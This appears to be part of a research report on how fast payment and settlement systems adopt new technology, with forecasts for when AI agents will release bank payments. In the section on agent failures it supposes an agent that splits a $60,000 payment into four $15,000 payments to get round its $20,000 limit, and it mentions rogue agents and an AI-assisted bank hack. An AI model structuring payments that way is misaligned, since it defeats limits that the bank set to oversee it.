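| December 2023 | 69% |
| January 2024 | 73% |
| 29 May 2024 | 94.55% |

The first two figures come from the SEC and the others from DTCC, and the cut-off times differ slightly. The affirmation rate rose by 23 percentage points in about twelve years, then by more than 25 in five months. The logistic curve through the December and January figures gives about 86% at the end of May. Firms exceeded that, as Swift's and Europe's users had exceeded their curves. The group with the lowest affirmation rate, custodians and managers who affirmed their own trades, improved most, from 51% in January to 88% in July, according to DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024).

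The industry ran a command centre during the transition and kept a telephone line open for more than 48 hours. Problems were most likely on Wednesday 29 May, when Friday's trades, on the old cycle, and Tuesday's, on the new one, settled together. DTCC (2024) reported that 1.90% of trades in the main netting system failed to settle on time that day, compared with an average of 2.01% earlier in May. The rate was 2.12% in July. The deposits that trading firms keep with DTCC's clearing subsidiary against defaults fell by 23%, from $12.8 billion to $9.8 billion. The drop was smaller than the simple calculation above suggests, presumably because the deposits also cover risks that don't shrink when the cycle gets shorter.

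Canada, Mexico, Argentina and Jamaica moved on 27 May, and Jamaica had announced its change only a week earlier. Peru moved a day later.

The case mostly fits the pattern. The change went ahead even though it involved many parties. The date was compulsory, and people did much of the work late. Fund managers already held the information that brokers needed, so nobody had to chase customers for it. People complained about competing projects, but the only delay was the two months between the SEC's proposed date and its final one. Mistakes were also fairly easy to repair, since a failed trade can usually settle a day or two late, and the rule lets the two sides agree on a different date.

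Settlement time fell from five days to three, then two, then one, but the three industry bodies warn against extrapolating from these cuts to same-day settlement. They argue that it would mean reinventing processes throughout the life of a trade, and that foreign exchange for overseas investors could not be completed in time.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The cases are not independent. Swift and Fedwire shared a message standard, many banks and some delays, so their two rows provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

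Every change in the table is also well documented, usually because an operator or regulator ran it in public, so banks that quietly gave up on a new core system are missing. One failure is documented, at the Australian exchange ASX, where the project began in 2016 and is due to finish in 2029. Adding it and FedNow, which is also unfinished, raises the median time from decision to near-complete use only from 89 months to 93, and the longest from about twelve years to at least thirteen. Undocumented failures could change these figures more.

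How long a change took depends on the starting date chosen, as with ISO 20022. One-day settlement took 15 months from the final rule, 29 from the industry's published plan and about 42 from when SIFMA says it began work.

The most serious problem is that authorities tend to set deadlines when success already looks likely. The SEC acted after the industry had prepared for two years. EU lawmakers settled on an end date when about a fifth of credit transfers had already moved, and Swift's users chose the format and the timetable themselves. These deadlines may have worked partly because the institutions were nearly able to meet them, so they don't show how a deadline would affect a network that was far from ready. The closest case is Swift's address rule, which Swift deferred when more than half of the addresses in payment messages still broke it.

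## What the record implies for AI agents in critical financial systems

AI researchers disagree about whether institutions will adopt capable agents slowly, as banks adopted most earlier technology, or much faster. Both sides published their main argument in April 2025 and have updated it since.

### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will be adopted slowly. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They expect it to spread most slowly where errors have serious consequences.

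Their evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason, they argue, is that testers cannot anticipate everything a complex model will meet in real use. A sepsis prediction tool that Epic sold to hospitals seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. A fraud model would have the same flaw if its training data showed which cards the bank had already blocked.

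Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology. His team tested agents built on models released over about 24 months and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A bank needs reliability as well as accuracy, because an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of tasks, or it might fail 30% of the time on any task. The bank could safely give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but it couldn't leave the second unsupervised on any task.

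Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated, or used where the stakes are high, but only two of the three at once. Falcon, the 1990s fraud model, fits this rule because it refused purchases automatically but could do only one job.

### The case for fast adoption

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. They replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that hospitals' official prediction tools are a poor guide to how fast AI spreads, because the most aggressive users set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of the doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having formally adopted it.

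One forecast of very fast AI progress lists AI companies, the government and the military as the three groups whose adoption matters most. Banks are not on the list, so the forecast doesn't by itself imply fast change in payments. But it also includes AI companies using superintelligent systems to remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Their forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, went from 2028 to 2030 within months of the scenario's publication. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* later reported that the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier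 and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027.

These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They cover what AI will be able to do, not whether a bank will let it release a payment.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in late 2025, the two camps expect industries to hand tasks to AI gradually until strong AGI arrives. They think AI may still be unusable in 2029 where very high assurance is necessary, and they oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Models have improved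 quickly in the year since the statement, so its view of 2029 may prove too cautious. Still, a bank planning for the next two or three years would get similar advice from both camps.

### Payment standards as a comparison

Swift's and Fedwire's format changes are a good comparison for agents that many institutions have to recognise, and a poor one for agents that work inside one bank:

| Use of an agent | Kind of change | Closest past case |
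|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents or suggesting actions | Firm-level | Mellon's fraud model, which flagged accounts for investigators |
| Rewriting a bank's software | Firm-level | TSB's core system |
| Releasing held payments within the bank's own limits | Firm-level | Falcon, where it refused purchases automatically |
| Paying from a customer's account on the customer's behalf | Needs shared rules | Chip cards, where card networks decided who bore the losses |
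| Dealing directly with another bank's agent | Needs shared rules | Swift's new format |

The comparison is imperfect even for the last two rows, because a new message format leaves most employees doing the same work, whereas an agent can change who does it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around the production line. If banks have to reorganise as thoroughly, adoption will take longer than the payment cases suggest. But the simplest uses will probably spread faster than those cases suggest, because an employee can start using a chatbot in minutes, without a project.

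### From capability to deployment

Programmers took up coding agents soon after the agents became useful, and one engineer used them to rewrite the Bun program in 11 days. Payment systems have usually adopted new technology more slowly. ISO 20022 and, in the United States, chip cards went largely unused for more than a decade after they became available. Most financial firms that say they are adopting agents are still running pilots. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises scepticism about such claims because banks have no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return.

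A rough calculation suggests why a bank might keep having employees approve payments even if it had a better model. Suppose an agent prepares 500,000 payments a year, averaging $18,000, and two employees who together cost $200,000 a year check each one. Assume that they catch every mistake and that the bank never recovers a bad payment. Dropping the checks saves money only if the agent makes no more than 11 bad payments a year, or about one in 45,000. If the average payment is $200, the limit is 1,000 bad payments a year, or one in 500.

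Employees miss mistakes, which lowers the reliability an agent needs, while fines and lost customers raise it. But the reliability needed differs so much between small and large payments that agents will probably be allowed to make small ones long before large ones. As agents become generally more capable, their payment limits would rise first, say from $200 to $2,000, and they would be allowed to send any amount only much later.

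### Who sets the pace

Regulators clearly set the pace for some changes, such as Europe's common direct debits and one-day settlement in the United States.

Regulators can also be slow to agree with each other. The FDIC took more than six years to adopt the April 2011 guidance on checking models, and did so in June 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). Banks kept using fraud models throughout, so slow guidance doesn't always mean slow adoption.

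Stanley (2026) points out in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that American regulators have indicated agents are changing too fast for definitive guidance, but that banks still have to deal with the risks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use existing tools to keep these systems safe. If either is right, banks needn't wait for a new rule before using agents.

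Banks have been stricter than their regulators on some points. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and others refused outside agents in October 2026 on their own initiative. Firms also blame poor data more than regulation for slow progress with AI. Regulators seem to matter most when a shared change needs a deadline or when an agent would move money without approval, and banks mostly set their own pace on everything else.

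### AI speeding up its own adoption

The time coding agents can save depends on how much of a project is coding, as with replacing a core system. Narayanan estimates that coding is perhaps a third of software development. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, connecting it to other systems and taking responsibility for it.

At that share, a 24-month project includes eight months of coding. Lifland and colleagues report Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles the speed of coding at leading AI companies, which would cut the project to 20 months. A staff survey at Anthropic gave a fourfold speedup, which would cut it to 18 months. Even instant coding would leave 16 months of other work. Agents may speed up some of that work too, but they can't do much to shorten the wait for other people, such as foreign suppliers who have to provide their town names so that payments meet Swift's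 address rule.

If the AI Futures Project is right about red tape, this would change, because a sufficiently capable AI might persuade boards and supervisors to decide faster. The payment cases can't test that argument. In the clearest example so far of a supervisor using AI in its own work, the OCC used it only to help draft its November framework.

### Announced dates as forecasts

Swift's new format, FedNow and one-day settlement all met their final dates, while Fedwire, Europe's common payments and TSB each took about a quarter longer than planned. Adding 25% to the announced schedules would therefore have given reasonable estimates for these cases, but not for Swift's start date or for the Australian exchange ASX, whose project will finish years late.

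AI forecasts have overrun by similar amounts. If AI progresses at 70% to 90% of a scenario's pace, it takes 11% to 43% longer to reach each point. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to treat the forecasts as serious estimates that tend to predict progress too early.

A deadline is more credible when whoever sets it can enforce it and publishes figures on readiness. Swift's own figures on addresses suggested trouble months before it deferred the rule. Most announcements about AI agents at banks include neither a deadline nor a measure of progress, so they are weak evidence of when banks will adopt them.

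### A forecast by authority level

The cases do support a simple forecast, which adds together three periods:

- Permission: the time until a bank's board and its supervisors accept what the agent may do.
- Building and testing: the time from then until first live use.
- Spread: the time from first live use to near-complete use.

Suppose a fraud check holds the Ohio building firm's $18,000 payment to its supplier in Texas. An agent reads the invoice and the firm's past payments, decides that the payment is genuine, and sends it over Fedwire without asking anyone, because the bank lets it release payments of up to $20,000. The table estimates when agents will handle at least 90% of such releases at large American banks, counting from December 2026:

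| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission (months) | 0 | 18 | 74 |
| Building and testing (months) | 6 | 24 | 52 |
| Spread (months) | 32 | 66 | 109 |
| Total (months) | 38 | 108 | 235 |
| First live use | June 2027 | June 2030 | June 2037 |
| Near-complete use | February 2030 | December 2035 | July 2046 |

For permission, the low value is zero because no American rule appears to forbid such an agent, and the OCC's framework allows for a person who only watches. The middle value is the time the Federal Reserve took to decide on longer Fedwire hours after proposing them. The high value is the FDIC's delay in adopting the 2011 guidance.

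*Building and testing.* The low and middle values are HNC's two figures for Falcon, up to six months to install it and two years to get it working well. The high value is for a bank that must first replace its core system. It adds the 28 months this took TSB to the same two years.

*Spread.* Swift's users had a deadline and took 32 months to move after the new format went live. Falcon had no deadline, and about 66 months after its launch HNC was warning investors that the market was filling up. The high value comes from Falcon's worldwide coverage, which was only 65% of card transactions after 109 months, so it may be too low.

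The middle result, near-complete use in December 2035, is the report's own estimate. Nobody has published a forecast for this use to compare it with.

The shortest and longest totals are less likely than they look, because all three periods would have to go very well or very badly together. If the three values for each period are equally likely and the periods are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations. Their median total is 130 months, which gives October 2037, and 19 of the 27 fall between February 2033 and November 2041. The median is later than the middle estimate because the high values are further from the middle than the low ones. A bank could shorten the total by building the agent while it waits for permission, which would move the middle estimate 18 months earlier, to June 2034.

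Strong AGI is a bigger source of doubt. In late 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival, all before the forecast's middle estimate. If they are right, the past is a weak guide to the forecast's later years, as Narayanan and Kapoor also accept. Even if building took no time, permission and spread would still take 84 months, until December 2033. A much earlier date would require AI to change how institutions make decisions.

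The same method gives rough middle estimates for the other levels of authority. All but one of the rows concern payments that a bank has held:

| What the agent may do | Permission | Building and testing | Spread | First live use | Near-complete use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read data or propose a release | 0 | Done | 66 | 2025 | December 2030 |
| Release a payment after approval | 0 | 24 | 66 | December 2028 | June 2034 |
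| Release payments within set limits | 18 | 24 | 66 | June 2030 | December 2035 |
| Pay from a customer's account, for the customer, within set limits | 18 | 57 | 32 | March 2033 | November 2035 |
| Act without limits | No past case | No past case | No past case | No estimate | No estimate |

The first row starts from June 2025, when BNY described its payment checker. The fourth row uses Swift's adoption times, because a customer's agent needs rules that many institutions share. In that row, near-complete use means that 90% of American accounts allow payments by customers' agents.

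The third and fourth rows end within a month of each other, but banks could start releasing payments through their own agents almost three years before customers' agents start. Banks would then spread the practice gradually, while customers' agents would spread fast if somebody could set a deadline and enforce it. No single American body can do that for transfers between bank accounts. FedNow, which also has no such deadline, has connected only about a fifth of institutions in three years, so November 2035 may be far too early for the fourth row.

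### What could break the pattern

#### Attackers using AI

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt technology, which complicates a simple reading of their own theory. The OCC warned in May 2026 that AI was making attacks on banks easier, faster and more sophisticated, according to Goodwin. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, as Anand and colleagues reported. They also quoted a senior executive at a large European bank who feared major damage to banking within six months.

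For defensive agents, the low values in the worked example look most realistic, and near-complete use could come by February 2030 or sooner. A bank under attack can't wait for an employee to approve every blocked login, and blocking the wrong customer is easier to undo than paying the wrong person. American regulators already ask banks whether they use agents for cyber defence.

The same pressure might delay agents that release payments, because banks would need the same security staff for both. Banks got 16 extra months to adopt the new Fedwire format, partly because they were also preparing for FedNow. A similar delay would push the middle estimate to April 2037.

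#### A serious agent failure

An agent can cause harm without malfunctioning. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal may take an unexpected action that creates a weakness, and that the problem can grow if the agent keeps working. Suppose a bank tells its agent to clear all held payments by 6 p.m. and gives it the $20,000 limit. To clear a $60,000 payment, the agent could cancel it and send four payments of $15,000 instead. Each is within the limit, and the day's total looks normal.

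Anand and colleagues also mention a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved rogue agents developed by OpenAI. A similar incident at a large bank would alarm supervisors but probably not end the use of agents. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading, and automated trading continued. A second round of rule-making as long as the first would delay the middle estimate by 18 months, to June 2037. If banks begin with low limits, the first failures should be small and the delay shorter.

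#### Unapproved use by staff

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Staff at all but one were using AI tools that their employer had not approved, and the exception had blocked such tools early. One manager guessed that 80% or 90% of people used them. Staff often kept using them after their employer provided an official tool. The researchers found no unapproved agents, and no unapproved AI tools in safety-critical work. They caution that finance may differ.

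If bank employees behave similarly, AI that reads and suggests is already more common than surveys of official projects show, and December 2030 could be years too late for the first row of the forecast. Unapproved use wouldn't bring forward the date when agents may release payments, because a chatbot in a browser has no access to Fedwire. But an employee who pastes in the details of each held payment and always follows the chatbot's advice has in effect let the chatbot decide, even though the bank would still record a human approval.

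#### Competition from lightly regulated firms

The AI Futures Project's point about aggressive users applies best here. The brokerage Robinhood already admits outside agents, and payments over the x402 protocol don't need a bank. If customers started moving deposits to such firms, banks might stop waiting for clearer guidance. Removing the permission period would bring the middle estimate forward to June 2034.

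Competition has less effect on the infrastructure. A new firm can let an agent spend money held on its own platform, but to pay someone at another bank, the firm still has to use Fedwire, FedNow or a card network and follow its rules. Early failures are also most likely at the firms most eager to use agents, and a failure there could slow adoption by everyone else.

### Signs to watch

| Sign | Points to faster adoption | Points to slower adoption |
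|---|---|---|
| The request for information on AI that American agencies promised in April 2026 | Agencies publish it and propose guidance during 2027 | They still haven't published it by the end of 2027 |
| Firms with agents past the pilot stage (23% in the last Cambridge survey) | Well above a third in the next survey | Still about a quarter |
| Reliability in tests like those by Narayanan's team | Rises much faster than ten points in two years | Keeps its slow pace while accuracy climbs |
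| Liability for payments by customers' agents | Card networks write a common rule, or regulators clarify Regulation E | Each bank sets its own terms |
| Swift's new date for structured addresses | Swift keeps it | Swift moves it again |

The most telling sign would be a large American bank announcing that an agent releases customers' payments without approval, and publishing the agent's limit and error rate. The low estimate for this is mid-2027, and the middle estimate is mid-2030. An announcement before the end of 2028 would mean that the middle estimates of the time needed for permission or building are too long, and the whole forecast should move earlier. If no bank has announced this by the end of 2031, the forecast should move later, unless banks have started without announcing it.
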